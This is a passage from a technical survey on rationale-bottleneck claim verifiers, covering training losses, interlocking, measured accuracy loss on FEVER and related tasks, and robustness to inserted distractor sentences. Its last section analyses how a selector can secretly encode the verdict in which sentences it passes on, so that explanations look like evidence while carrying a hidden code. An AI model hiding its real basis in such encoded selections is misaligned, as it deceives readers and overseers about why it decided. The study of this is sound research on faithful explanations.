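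Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1 and found that its value mattered little. Taken literally, though, a β of 1 makes the KL term very strong. A selector that is certain about two sentences out of ten incurs a total KL penalty of 5.0, while a verdict model that guesses between two verdicts has a loss of 0.69. The total loss would then be lowest with every probability fairly close to 0.2 and the useful sentences a little higher. These probabilities can still rank the sentences well, but they should not be read as confidence. Anyone who reimplements the loss should check whether the code sums or averages the KL term over sentences, because this changes its strength about tenfold.

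The target π has to stay fixed. If it is learned, training can push both π and every *pⱼ* towards 1, which makes the KL term vanish while the verdict model reads the entire document. Paranjape and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty that grows with π, and their system then selected 14% of the sentences for FEVER.

To get a gradient through the random mask, they use Gumbel-Softmax. It replaces the yes-or-no draw with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the selector's output. The usual form for a choice between two options is

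m = σ((log(p / (1 − p)) + n) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *n* is random noise (the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution), and τ is a temperature. Paranjape and colleagues set τ to 0.7. For a sentence with a selection probability of 0.3, noise of 1.5 gives a mask value of 0.72 and noise of −0.5 gives 0.13. The value exceeds one half with probability *p*, as it should. Because the noise does not depend on the selector's weights, the program can calculate how a small change in *p* would have changed the mask, and from there the verdict loss.

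Paranjape and colleagues give a shorter formula, with log *p* and a single Gumbel draw. This is probably shorthand. Implementing it literally would be a mistake, because even a sentence with a selection probability of 1 would get a sampled value above one half only 63% of the time.

The exclusion guarantee does not hold during training because the masks are fractional. A mask value of 0.13 weakens a sentence without removing it, so the verdict model can learn from text that it will not see when checking new claims. For those claims, Sparse IB ranks the sentences by *pⱼ* and passes on only the top 20%, in full. The guarantee depends on this hard mask, which also gives the verdict model a kind of input it did not train on.

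The training loss uses no gold rationales, but Paranjape and colleagues chose their settings, including π, according to how well the model's rationales agreed with human ones on validation data. Someone without annotations would have to tune by accuracy, which favours longer rationales. Paranjape and colleagues also trained a version with gold rationales for a quarter of the training claims, replacing the KL term with one that rewards high probabilities for gold sentences. On FEVER, this brought the verdicts close to those of a full-text model.

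### Judging each sentence alone

Glockner and colleagues need no random masks, because a model that selects a single sentence can try them all. As described earlier, their BERT network scores each verdict for every claim-sentence pair and for the claim alone, and the highest of these raw scores, or logits, is its confidence in that input. A softmax function turns the confidences, written *cᵢ*, into weights that add up to 1, and the loss is a weighted sum:

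wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × lᵢ

where *lᵢ* is the cross-entropy from input *i* alone. The table shows this for three sentences from the Crawford document, with invented logits. The correct verdict is "supported" and τ is 1.

| Input | Logit for supported | Logit for refuted | Confidence | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
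| "Crawford married four times." | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Sentence about her divorces | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Sentence about her children | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

"Crawford married four times" has the highest confidence, so it becomes the rationale, and its higher logit gives the verdict "supported". The weighted loss is 0.29. The sentence about her divorces contributes 0.21 of that because the model misclassified it as evidence of only three marriages.

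Training can reduce the loss by correcting the reading of a sentence or by shifting weight away from it. The weights contribute *wᵢ*(*lᵢ* − loss)/τ to the gradient for *cᵢ*, so an input loses confidence if its loss is above the weighted average of 0.29 and gains confidence if its loss is below it. In the example, the sentence with the plain statement gains confidence and the other three inputs lose it. For the divorce sentence, lowering the logit for "refuted" both improves the reading and reduces the confidence.

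The temperature τ controls how quickly the model concentrates on one sentence. At τ = 2, the best sentence has a weight of 0.50 and the model still learns from the others. At τ = 0.5, that weight rises to 0.94 and the others have little effect. The softmax is essential because if the raw confidences multiplied the losses, the model could push the total towards minus infinity by giving every input a large negative confidence.

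The method needs only verdict labels, but it can also use gold rationales. When it does, Glockner and colleagues add a loss that treats each sentence's confidence as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the sentence is gold. For gold sentences, they use the logit of the correct verdict instead of the highest logit, so that training raises the correct verdict's logit even when another verdict's is higher.

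Without gold rationales, the network's initial parameters can matter a great deal. Suppose an untrained network gives the sentence about Crawford's children logits of 3.0 and −1.0, and all the other inputs logits near zero. That sentence gets a weight of 0.87 and a tiny loss, so training makes the model still more confident in it. Training on refuted claims will penalize the same preference, but it can persist if it happens to correlate with the labels. Glockner and colleagues saw something like this on MultiRC. In two of three runs, about half of the selected sentences were gold, but in the third none were. They suspect that an unlucky initialization let the model settle on arbitrary features too quickly.

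A more basic difficulty is that some documents contain evidence on both sides. A negative film review often praises the actors before it criticises the plot. During training, the model must either learn to label the praise negative or become less confident that praise is positive, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. Without gold rationales, it recognised 93% of the negative reviews and 32% of the positive ones. This problem doesn't arise in FEVER, because each document contains evidence only for or only against the claim. News coverage often contains both, so a verifier that checks it would probably need gold rationales to learn which sentence should decide the verdict.

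### Interlocking

Joint training can fail even when the gradient is accurate. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such failure, called interlocking. Suppose a document has a good sentence and a poor one, and the selector starts with the poor one. The verdict model learns to predict from that sentence and never learns to use the good one. If the selector then selects the good sentence, the verdict model handles it badly and the loss rises. The selector therefore returns to the poor sentence, and the verdict model specialises in it further.

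Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a table of invented payoffs, given here as losses:

| | Verdict model tuned to the good sentence | Verdict model tuned to the poor sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the good sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the poor sentence | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but if the selector and the verdict model start at a loss of 2, they can reach it only by changing at the same time. Changing the selector alone raises the loss to 10, and changing the verdict model alone raises it to 20.

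Changing the selector gradually does not solve this. Suppose the selector picks the good sentence with probability *a*. A verdict model tuned to the good sentence then has an average loss of *a* + 20(1 − *a*), and one tuned to the poor sentence has 10*a* + 2(1 − *a*). If we use whichever model has the lower loss at each value of *a*, the loss starts at 2 when *a* is 0, rises to 7.3 when *a* is two thirds, and falls to 1 when *a* is 1. Training that only takes steps that lower the loss therefore cannot move from the poor sentence to the good one.

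*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proves that, in general, the loss under the best verdict model for each selector is concave in the selector's probabilities. This means that a mixture of two selection policies never has a lower loss than the same weighted average of their separate losses. With a fixed verdict model, the two are equal. But a verdict model trained on the mixture has to fit both policies, so it does no better on either one than a model trained for that policy alone. Low points therefore tend to lie at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and there can be many such corners.

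The theorem shows that traps are possible, but not that every system has them, because a straight line also counts as concave and has no hill. If the verdict model is flexible enough to use both sentences well at once, the loss may fall steadily as the selector moves to the better one. But the verdict model can learn to use the better sentence only if the selector sometimes picks it, so a selector that settles on the worse sentence too early can still get stuck.

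Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews by training the verdict model on only the first sentence of each review before joint training began. The first sentence is usually about appearance, and it contains the right evidence for smell in 0.5% of test reviews. For smell, the jointly trained selector chose the first sentence in 14.5% of reviews after 10 epochs of this pretraining, 31.2% after 15 epochs, and 80.5% after 20. For palate, it chose the first sentence in every review after 20 epochs.

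Their remedy, A2R, adds a second verdict model during training that receives the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it still uses the unselected sentences. The selector learns from this second model, and an extra loss term keeps the two verdict models' outputs close. For new inputs, A2R uses only the verdict model that receives the selected text, which preserves the exclusion guarantee.

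A2R usually helped. For smell, it reduced the share of first-sentence selections after the 20-epoch false start from 80.5% to 41.5%. For palate, the selector still chose the first sentence 97% of the time. Yu and colleagues then removed the link between the two verdict models, so that the selector learned only from the weighted text. In theory this setup should not interlock, but the selector still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suggest that the long false start left the network's gradients too small for it to learn. If so, some of the poor selections in this experiment came from a badly overtrained starting point rather than from the interlocking the theorem describes. The experiments also used small recurrent networks, so the rates may not carry over to BERT.

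The pipeline and FRESH cannot interlock, because the selector is finished before the verdict model starts to learn. Glockner and colleagues' method can interlock, because its weighted loss is exactly the average loss of a selector that picks sentence *i* with probability *wᵢ*, which is the same form as the loss in the theorem. A high temperature early in training should help prevent this, since it keeps some weight on every sentence.

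*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* avoids interlocking by removing the bottleneck. A single model classifies the full text and produces a mask for each class. During training, the masked text is run back through the model, but the result is used to improve only the masks. The classifier therefore never depends on a poor selection, but there is no longer a guarantee that the unselected text had no effect on the prediction.

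### Spotting a failed run

Accuracy does not reliably reveal these failures. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added a comma or full stop to the start of each review's first sentence, choosing the mark so that it matched the rating 80% of the time. For palate ratings, the ordinary jointly trained system selected the first sentence in every review, yet its accuracy was only 1.6 points below that of A2R, which selected it in 29.6% of reviews. A useless selector could be even harder to notice on FEVER, where many verdicts can be predicted from the claim's wording.

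A builder should therefore track what the selector picks during training. The share of sentences selected shows whether it has collapsed to picking everything or nothing, and a count of picks by position in the document shows whether it favors the opening sentence regardless of the claim. A few hundred claims with gold rationales are enough to estimate how often the selector finds the right evidence, even if the training method doesn't use gold rationales. Repeating the run with several random seeds is also worthwhile, because one run of Glockner and colleagues' model on MultiRC never found a gold sentence, and a builder who trained only once could have gotten that result.

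## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

A verdict model that reads only one or two sentences may misjudge a claim it would have judged correctly from the whole document, so the exclusion guarantee usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Published losses on FEVER range from almost nothing to about seven points. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and use BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments show which comparisons are misleading and where the loss grows.

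### A fair comparison

The main comparison is between the bottleneck model and a full-text model built from the same pretrained network and trained on the same claims. If one model used a larger or newer network, the difference in accuracy would reflect both the bottleneck and the better network.

A model trained and tested on gold rationales also helps separate the accuracy lost by shortening the input from the accuracy lost by selecting the wrong sentences. Its input is about as short as that of the bottleneck's verdict model, but people chose the evidence. On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues got an F1 of 89.5 from the full text, 91.8 from gold rationales and 84.7 from Sparse IB without rationale labels. Shortening the input therefore did not itself lower F1. The loss came mainly from poor selection, and perhaps partly from training on fractional masks.

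Every system also needs the same length budget, because a selector that passes on nearly all the text will lose almost no accuracy. Each system needs several runs, because a single run could give a fair idea of its accuracy but a poor idea of its rationales. Over three random seeds on FEVER, the verdict accuracy of Glockner and colleagues' unsupervised model had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while the F1 score of its selections had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

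Comparisons often overlook that a bottleneck trained on gold rationales has information an ordinary full-text model lacks. Chen and colleagues gave a full-text model the same labels by training it to mark the gold sentences as a second task, and its FEVER accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.9%. Their bottleneck with rationale labels scored 90.2%, which is 0.5 points below the ordinary full-text model and 1.7 points below the one trained with the same labels.

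### The results on FEVER

The table gives the main results on the two-verdict version of FEVER. Paranjape and colleagues report weighted F1, averaged over five seeds, and the other two groups report accuracy. The test claims also differ, since always giving the same verdict scores 49.6% on Glockner and colleagues' data and 50.7% on Chen and colleagues'. Comparing models within a column is therefore safer than comparing them across columns.

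| Model | Paranjape and colleagues | Glockner and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Full text, with rationale labels | – | – | 91.9 |
| Bottleneck, no rationale labels | 84.7 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| Bottleneck, labels for 25% of examples | 88.8 | – | – |
| Bottleneck, labels for all examples | – | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Separately trained pipeline | 85.0 | 87.8 | – |
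| Gold rationales | 91.8 | – | – |

Without rationale labels, Glockner and colleagues' model matched the full-text model, while Sparse IB lost 4.8 points. Glockner and colleagues' model selects a single sentence, which suits this dataset because one sentence is nearly always enough to judge the claim. It also tries every sentence and never trains on partly hidden text. Chen and colleagues' bottleneck, adapted from Sparse IB, lost only 2.9 points, so the loss can vary even for one method. They also tested SPECTRA, which finds its mask by solving an optimization problem instead of sampling, and it lost 6.7 points.

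Training on rationale labels recovers most of the lost accuracy. Paranjape and colleagues came within 0.7 points of the full-text model with labels for a quarter of the training examples, and further labels helped less and less. A quarter of this training set is still about 24,000 claims, a large annotation project for most builders. For Glockner and colleagues' model, rationale labels improved FEVER accuracy mainly when training data was scarce.

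A loss of 4.8 points is larger than it may sound, because a verifier can get most FEVER verdicts right without any evidence. The claim-only model discussed earlier scored about 79%. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a model on claims with their documents, then hid the documents at test time. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.7%. Evidence therefore adds roughly 10 to 14 points on this dataset, and Sparse IB without labels lost between a third and a half of that gain.

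### Why gold rationales can beat the full text

A model can do better with less evidence. The simplest explanation is that annotators have already found the relevant part of the document, while a small model that reads everything has to find that part itself among distractions.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) gives an example from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. In the passage, Susan has five friends and calls all of them about a birthday party. The question is how many people she called, and the proposed answer is five. A bottleneck model trained without rationale labels missed the key words and rejected the answer, but accepted it when given the human rationale.

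The advantage of gold rationales over full documents varies a lot between datasets. Carton and colleagues took a BERT model trained on full documents and, without retraining it, tested it on gold rationales alone. Its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC but fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER. This test may underestimate the value of the rationales, because the model had not been trained on such short inputs. When Carton and colleagues trained on both full documents and gold rationales, FEVER accuracy from the rationales rose slightly above the full-text baseline.

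Training on gold rationales can also make them look more useful than they are, since people choose them knowing the right verdict and the choice may reveal it. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model trained this way predicted labels from the rationales with almost 100% accuracy. Carton and colleagues attribute this to label leakage, because the annotators followed different instructions for different labels. Similar leakage could explain some of the 2.3-point advantage of gold rationales in Paranjape and colleagues' FEVER results. A score from gold rationales is a useful reference point, but a deployed selector may be unable to reach it because it has to choose rationales without access to the verdict.

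Gold rationales can even mislead. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The document says the company has belonged to Wanda Group since 2016, but the annotators left that sentence out of the rationale. On MultiRC, the BERT model gave a wrong answer from 26% of the human rationales, and in about a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full passage.

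### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Verdict accuracy alone can greatly understate the loss. Glockner and colleagues also measured joint accuracy, which counts a result as correct only if the verdict is right and the selection contains every sentence of at least one gold rationale.

| Model on FEVER | Verdict accuracy | Joint accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence, no rationale labels | 90.1 | 72.2 | 17.9 |
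| Single sentence, with rationale labels | 90.7 | 83.9 | 6.8 |
| Separately trained pipeline | 87.8 | 78.1 | 9.7 |

Labels raised the single-sentence model's verdict accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its joint accuracy by 11.7. The unsupervised model beats the pipeline by 2.3 points on verdict accuracy but trails it by 5.9 on joint accuracy. It might therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who wants only a verdict, but probably not for someone who will show the rationale to readers.

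Some of the 17.9 points may come from good sentences that annotators did not mark. A selector trained on gold rationales also learns the annotators' habits, such as which of two adequate sentences they would mark, and this raises joint accuracy without improving the evidence. Glockner and colleagues consider unsupervised rationales more trustworthy because the model selects them only for their usefulness to the verdict. This argument seems weak on FEVER to the extent that the claim's wording already reveals the verdict, because many sentences will then appear equally useful.

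Joint accuracy also doesn't show that the verdict depended on the rationale. Atanasova and colleagues tested a model that reads the whole document and marks sentences in it, and its joint accuracy on FEVER was 80.1%. When they ran it on only the sentences it had selected, it kept its original verdict for 85.1% of claims. It did so equally often when given only the sentences it had *not* selected. Some documents contain a second sentence that could support the verdict, but the wording of the claims probably explains much of this result.

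### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

On MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence models gave correct verdicts about as often as their full-text model, even though every gold rationale has at least two sentences. The full-text model was 67.7% accurate, and the single-sentence models scored 66.8% without rationale labels and 69.1% with them. The single-sentence models' joint accuracy was necessarily zero, because they could not select a complete rationale. A model that could select two sentences reached a joint accuracy of 7.1% with labels and 0.1% without.

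The likely explanation is that the full-text model wasn't combining sentences either. Glockner and colleagues grouped the test items by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 items that all three got right, but only 11.8 on the 641 that none got right. Some overlap is expected because all the models started from BERT and learned from the same examples. Still, the result suggests that the bottleneck matched a weak baseline on MultiRC, and that a full-text model that did combine sentences might have scored much higher.

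Paranjape and colleagues' results allow the same comparison across four tasks, scored by weighted F1. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and Evidence Inference consists of questions on what a clinical trial found about a treatment.

| Task | Full text | Gold rationales | Sparse IB, no rationale labels | Sparse IB, 25% labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
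| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 |

Sparse IB without labels loses between 0.4 and 5.8 points compared with using the full text. Compared with using gold rationales, it loses 7.1 points on FEVER, 14.5 on MultiRC, 20.7 on BoolQ and 25.4 on Evidence Inference. The full-text model also fails to use the evidence well on the harder tasks, so comparing against it makes the bottleneck's loss look small. The Evidence Inference gap is also partly due to how passages were selected. The articles were too long for BERT, so Paranjape and colleagues first picked one passage from each by word matching, and only 51.8% of those passages contained a gold rationale.

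The most direct evidence on multi-step claims comes from Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*. They took the FEVEROUS claims not labelled "not enough information" and paired each with 20 sentences and table cells. In the test set, an average of 4.26 of these belonged to the gold rationale. A prediction counted towards joint accuracy only if it had the right verdict and the full gold rationale.

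| System on FEVEROUS | Verdict accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence selection, no rationale labels | 52.9 | 1.1 |
| Two-sentence selection, with labels | 74.4 | 11.8 |
| Sparse IB, no labels | 77.3 | 15.8 |
| Sparse IB, with labels | 79.2 | 16.4 |
| Separately trained pipeline | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| Si and colleagues' system, no labels | 85.2 | 41.2 |

Without rationale labels, the two-sentence method did no better here than always answering "supported", although it had matched full-text accuracy on FEVER. It was at a disadvantage because two sentences can't cover a four-part rationale. Sparse IB got more than three quarters of the verdicts right, but it got both the verdict right and the full evidence for only about one claim in six.

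These results don't show clearly how much accuracy is lost. Nearly every bottleneck appears to gain accuracy over Si and colleagues' full-text BERT baseline, which scored only 65.2%. But the full-evidence model behind their own system, which is built on the stronger RoBERTa network, scored 85.6%, about eight points above Sparse IB. Si and colleagues also say the pipeline judges the claim from its single highest-scoring piece of evidence, yet they report that its rationales contained 87% of the gold evidence. The reported rationales probably include more than the verdict model read.

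Their own system weights the pieces of evidence instead of removing them, and information passes between them before the final selection, so it isn't a strict bottleneck. It also fits its weights separately to each claim, and rewards weights that reproduce the verdict of the model given all the evidence. Its accuracy of 85.2% is therefore unsurprisingly close to that model's 85.6%, and is weak evidence of how well a verdict model could perform with the extract alone.

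Reading the sentences together seems to help. Atanasova and colleagues' model encodes the whole passage at once and reached 71.4% accuracy on MultiRC. This design gives up the exclusion guarantee, yet its joint accuracy, the share of results with both the right verdict and the full evidence, was only 16.2%. Training the model to make similar selections when random words were hidden raised joint accuracy, but only to 19.3%.

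### Short extracts

The FRESH experiments show how the loss varies with the selector when it can keep only a small part of the text. On Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues let it keep 10% of each abstract, or about 35 words. The full-text model had a macro F1 of 73, and the best version of FRESH reached 68, but its individual runs ranged from 59 to 73, so a single run could have suggested no loss. Lei and colleagues' jointly trained system reached 53 at best. On MultiRC, with 20% of each passage, or about 59 words, the full-text model scored 68, FRESH 67, and the jointly trained system 64.

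FRESH seems to lose almost no accuracy on MultiRC when judged by the classifier, but the human study described earlier gives a less favorable impression. People judging from FRESH's unbroken extracts were right only four percentage points more often than people judging from random ones. Jain and colleagues used 100 test items, with a majority vote of three crowd workers on each, so this difference could easily be chance. The workers were also slightly less confident with FRESH's extracts than with random ones (2.78 versus 2.85 on a four-point scale), and far more confident with human rationales (3.50).

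The classifier scored one point lower on FRESH's extracts than on the full text, but people scored 18 points lower on the extracts than on human rationales. Losing information that a small classifier couldn't have used doesn't lower its score. On film reviews, the gap for people was only seven points. Opinions usually recur throughout a review, so an extract that misses one often contains another. Jain and colleagues left Evidence Inference out of the human study because the dataset requires expert knowledge.

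When the right rationale length is uncertain, keeping slightly too much text is safer than keeping too little. Carton and colleagues removed random words from MultiRC's human rationales, and the rationales lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER, the rationales had to keep more than 90% of their words to be worth using. A builder could penalize the selector more for missing gold sentences than for including unnecessary ones during training, as Carton and colleagues did, but readers would then have more text to check.

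### Distracting text

A bottleneck can also protect accuracy, because the verdict model doesn't receive misleading text that the selector leaves out. Chen and colleagues tested this on FEVER by replacing words in the claim to make a distracting sentence and adding it to the document. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried," which doesn't change the correct verdict. The figures below average the results of adding the sentence at the beginning and at the end.

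| Model | Original accuracy | With added sentence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 | 77.9 | 12.8 |
| Full text, with rationale labels | 91.9 | 77.1 | 14.8 |
| Bottleneck, no labels | 87.8 | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| Bottleneck, with labels | 90.2 | 81.4 | 8.8 |

The bottleneck model was less accurate on ordinary documents and more accurate on altered ones. Without rationale labels, it would be more accurate overall if more than about 38% of documents contained the kind of sentence found in the altered ones. With labels for both models, the threshold is about 28%. Few collections of ordinary text would reach either threshold, but a verifier that reads pages written by people trying to fool it might encounter that many.

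The labels made the bottleneck more accurate but also easier to distract. When Chen and colleagues put the sentence made from the claim at the beginning, the selector trained with labels picked it for 88% of claims, compared with 56% for the selector trained without them. The selector trained with labels had probably learned that gold sentences share words with the claim, as the inserted sentence also does.

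Chen and colleagues improved accuracy on the altered documents by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training document and penalizing the selector for choosing them. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.0% without rationale labels and from 81.4% to 86.1% with them, while accuracy on the original documents fell by only 0.2 points. Training with these unrelated sentences helped the selector avoid distractors that were related to the claims.

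This protection fails when the distraction resembles evidence. On hotel reviews judged for cleanliness, the bottleneck's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%, while the full-text model's fell from 99.5% to 79.3%. When the added sentence described a car as "clean" or "dirty", the selector picked that word 98.5% of the time. Once selected, the misleading word does more harm in a short rationale because it makes up more of the verdict model's input.

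### Text from a new domain

A selector also has to work on text unlike its training data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one kind of review and tested them on another, for 12 combinations of datasets. They compared FRESH with a full-text BERT, and they compared HardKuma, a jointly trained system built on a small recurrent network, with a full-text network of the same type.

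HardKuma showed no statistically significant loss in 9 of the 12 combinations, and FRESH showed none in 5 when it used its better methods of scoring words. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models can be used outside their training domain, often with performance comparable to full text. That conclusion is generous, because a test with only five runs per model can easily miss a real difference, and two models can be comparable because both have failed. For example, when trained on film reviews from IMDB and tested on business reviews from Yelp, HardKuma had an F1 of 47.2 and its full-text counterpart had 41.0, while FRESH had 87.8.

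With the word-scoring method that was usually best, FRESH fell furthest below the full-text model when it was trained on Yelp and tested on single sentences from film reviews. FRESH scored 59.3 and the full-text model 86.8. Those sentences average about 17 words, so a budget of 10% or 20% leaves two to four words. That few words can be enough, since a FRESH model trained on the same kind of sentence scored 87.7. The Yelp model probably did worse because it was trained on longer extracts. A budget set as a percentage should therefore have a minimum length if documents vary in size.

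These are all sentiment tasks, in which words such as "amazing" mean much the same across domains. A claim verifier that moves from Wikipedia to court records or medical papers has to recognize new kinds of evidence, so its selector may transfer less well. The full-text model would also get worse, so a builder needs to test both models to know how much of the drop comes from the bottleneck.

### Measuring the loss with current models

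Current language models are much better at finding and combining passages, so these losses may not apply to them. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) gives GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B six examples in the prompt, tests how well they highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia documents, and scores the highlights by precision and recall. This kind of test measures the selector, but not how much accuracy a separate verdict model loses by reading only the highlights.

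The accuracy lost to a bottleneck could shrink as models improve, because a better selector would miss less evidence, or it could grow, because a better full-text model would gain more from the context that the bottleneck removes. To measure the loss, a builder can give one language model the same claims under four conditions: with the full document, with the selector's extract, with the gold rationale, and with no evidence. Each condition should be run in a fresh conversation so that nothing from the full document remains in the model's input.

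The condition without evidence matters more for these models than it did for BERT, because their training data probably included most of Wikipedia. If a model learned in training how many times Joan Crawford married, it can give the right verdict from a useless extract, and the bottleneck will appear not to reduce accuracy. Claims about events after the training data ends, or about private documents, would give a more reliable estimate of the loss.

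## How a selection can carry the verdict

A verifier may lose little accuracy when a bottleneck is added, either because its selector finds good evidence or because the selector predicts the verdict from the full document and encodes it in the choice of text to pass on. In the second case, the verdict model would be accurate even when the rationales are useless as evidence.

### One sentence out of ten

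Suppose a document has ten sentences and the selector passes exactly one to the predictor. A choice among *n* options can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question, so a choice among ten can carry about 3.3 bits. A verdict of supported or refuted needs only one bit, and a three-way verdict needs about 1.6. The selector can therefore encode the verdict in its choice of sentence, whatever that sentence is about.

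The selector could signal its verdict by choosing an odd-numbered sentence for "supported" and an even-numbered one for "refuted". For example, sentence 4 of Crawford's document might be "Crawford married four times", and sentence 7 might describe the unflattering photographs. Given the claim that she had four marriages, the selector reads sentence 4, decides on "supported", and sends sentence 7 to the verdict model. The verdict model then correctly answers "supported" because the sentence is odd-numbered, even though it only describes photographs.

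Removing the unselected text defeats this code by hiding the selected sentence's position, but the selector can still signal the verdict through any visible property that some sentences have and others lack, such as a comma. If each sentence has an even chance of containing a comma, only 2 in 1,024 ten-sentence documents will have commas in all of their sentences or in none. Even a property found in one sentence in ten would work for about 65% of ten-sentence documents.

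A selector can also encode the verdict using only good evidence. The Crawford document has two sentences that settle how often she married, one short and one long. Both support the claim that she married four times and refute the claim that she married three times. A selector could pass on the short sentence for true claims and the long one for false claims. Readers would see a relevant sentence every time, but the verdict model could ignore the number of marriages and rely only on the sentence's length.

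The choice of which text to select can carry more information when the rationale is longer. Choosing two sentences out of ten allows 45 possible pairs, or 5.5 bits, and choosing 65 tokens from a typical 327-token FEVER document can carry about 230 bits. The verdict model also sees the claim, so the selector doesn't have to supply the whole verdict. A model that reads only the claim is right about 79% of the time on two-verdict FEVER, so the selector has to supply at most 0.74 bits on average.

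### The cheapest solution under joint training

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training can favour such codes. Their lemma concerns an input with *D* features, which could be pixels, tokens or sentences, and a label with *K* possible values. The verdict model sees a mask token in place of each unselected feature, so it can tell which ones the selector chose. The lemma has three conditions:

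- The input fully determines the label.
- *K* is no larger than *D*.
- The training loss includes a penalty that rises with every extra feature selected.

Under these conditions, the best possible jointly trained system selects at most one feature from each input.

In the proof, one mask selects nothing and *D* masks select a single feature each. These *D* + 1 masks are enough to give every label its own. The selector can then classify the input itself and output the mask for that label, and the verdict model only has to map the mask back to the label. The predictions are already perfect, so selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving them.

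A FEVER document has about 12 sentences and two possible verdicts, so *K* is well below *D*. The lemma doesn't require the selected sentence to be irrelevant. If one sentence always settles the claim, an honest selector also needs only one, but the code can use the empty mask too, which selects nothing. A selector that passes on one sentence for "supported" and none for "refuted" selects half a sentence on average when the verdicts are balanced. If the verdict can be guessed from the claim's wording, the selector could pass on a sentence only when that guess is wrong, which happens for about 21% of claims. A penalty on length would then favour the code over the honest rationale.

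Jethani and colleagues found codes of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained L2X, a joint method with a fixed limit on the number of features, to select one pixel out of 784. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. One pixel contains very little information about a digit, and an evaluator trained on random sets of pixels classified only 11.4% of the digits correctly from the same selections. A second joint method, which had a length penalty instead of a fixed limit, marked some digits, including 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none.

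Real labels are rarely certain, so the first condition will usually fail. Another of their lemmas covers this case by having each mask represent a probability instead of a label. For example, reporting the probability of "supported" to the nearest percent requires 101 different masks. A selector with 12 sentences can make 79 masks using up to two sentences and 299 using up to three, so it needs to select at most three. A selector with 327 tokens needs to select only one. The lemma shows that such a code exists but doesn't show that it would be the best solution.

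### Why length penalties do not help

The length penalty of Lei and colleagues counts selected words and the breaks between them, so two sentences of the same length receive the same penalty whether or not they bear on the claim. Sparse IB, from Paranjape and colleagues, has the same limitation. Its penalty sums the KL divergence of each sentence's selection probability from a fixed target of 0.2. If one of ten sentences has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.1, the penalty is 1.48 no matter which sentence has the 0.9. Under either method, a selection that presents evidence therefore receives the same penalty as one that encodes the verdict in the choice of sentence, if the two are equally long and equally certain.

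Some codes incur a lower penalty than selecting the actual evidence. Suppose the selector always includes the first sentence for supported claims and never includes it for refuted ones, while every other sentence keeps its probability of 0.2. The penalty is 1.61 for a supported claim and 0.22 for a refuted one, or 0.92 on average. A selector that always includes the one sentence that settles the claim, and leaves the rest at 0.2, incurs a penalty of 1.61 every time.

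The penalty limits the total information the mask carries about the document. But honest selection may take the full 3.3 bits to identify the right sentence out of ten, whereas a code for the verdict takes only one bit. Strengthening the penalty would probably eliminate honest selection before it eliminated the code.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

An honest selection also says something about the verdict, because a sentence that supports the claim is more likely to come from a document that supports it. The problem arises when the act of selection adds information that the sentence itself doesn't contain. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define two forms of this:

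- A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose these sentences changes the probability of the verdict, when we already know what the sentences say.
- A selector has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probability of what the unselected sentences say.

In symbols, let *S* be the set of selected sentences, *x_S* their text, *x_rest* the remaining text and *y* the verdict. A selector has neither kind of leakage if, for every selection it might make,

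p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, selector chose S)

p(x_rest | x_S) = p(x_rest | x_S, selector chose S)

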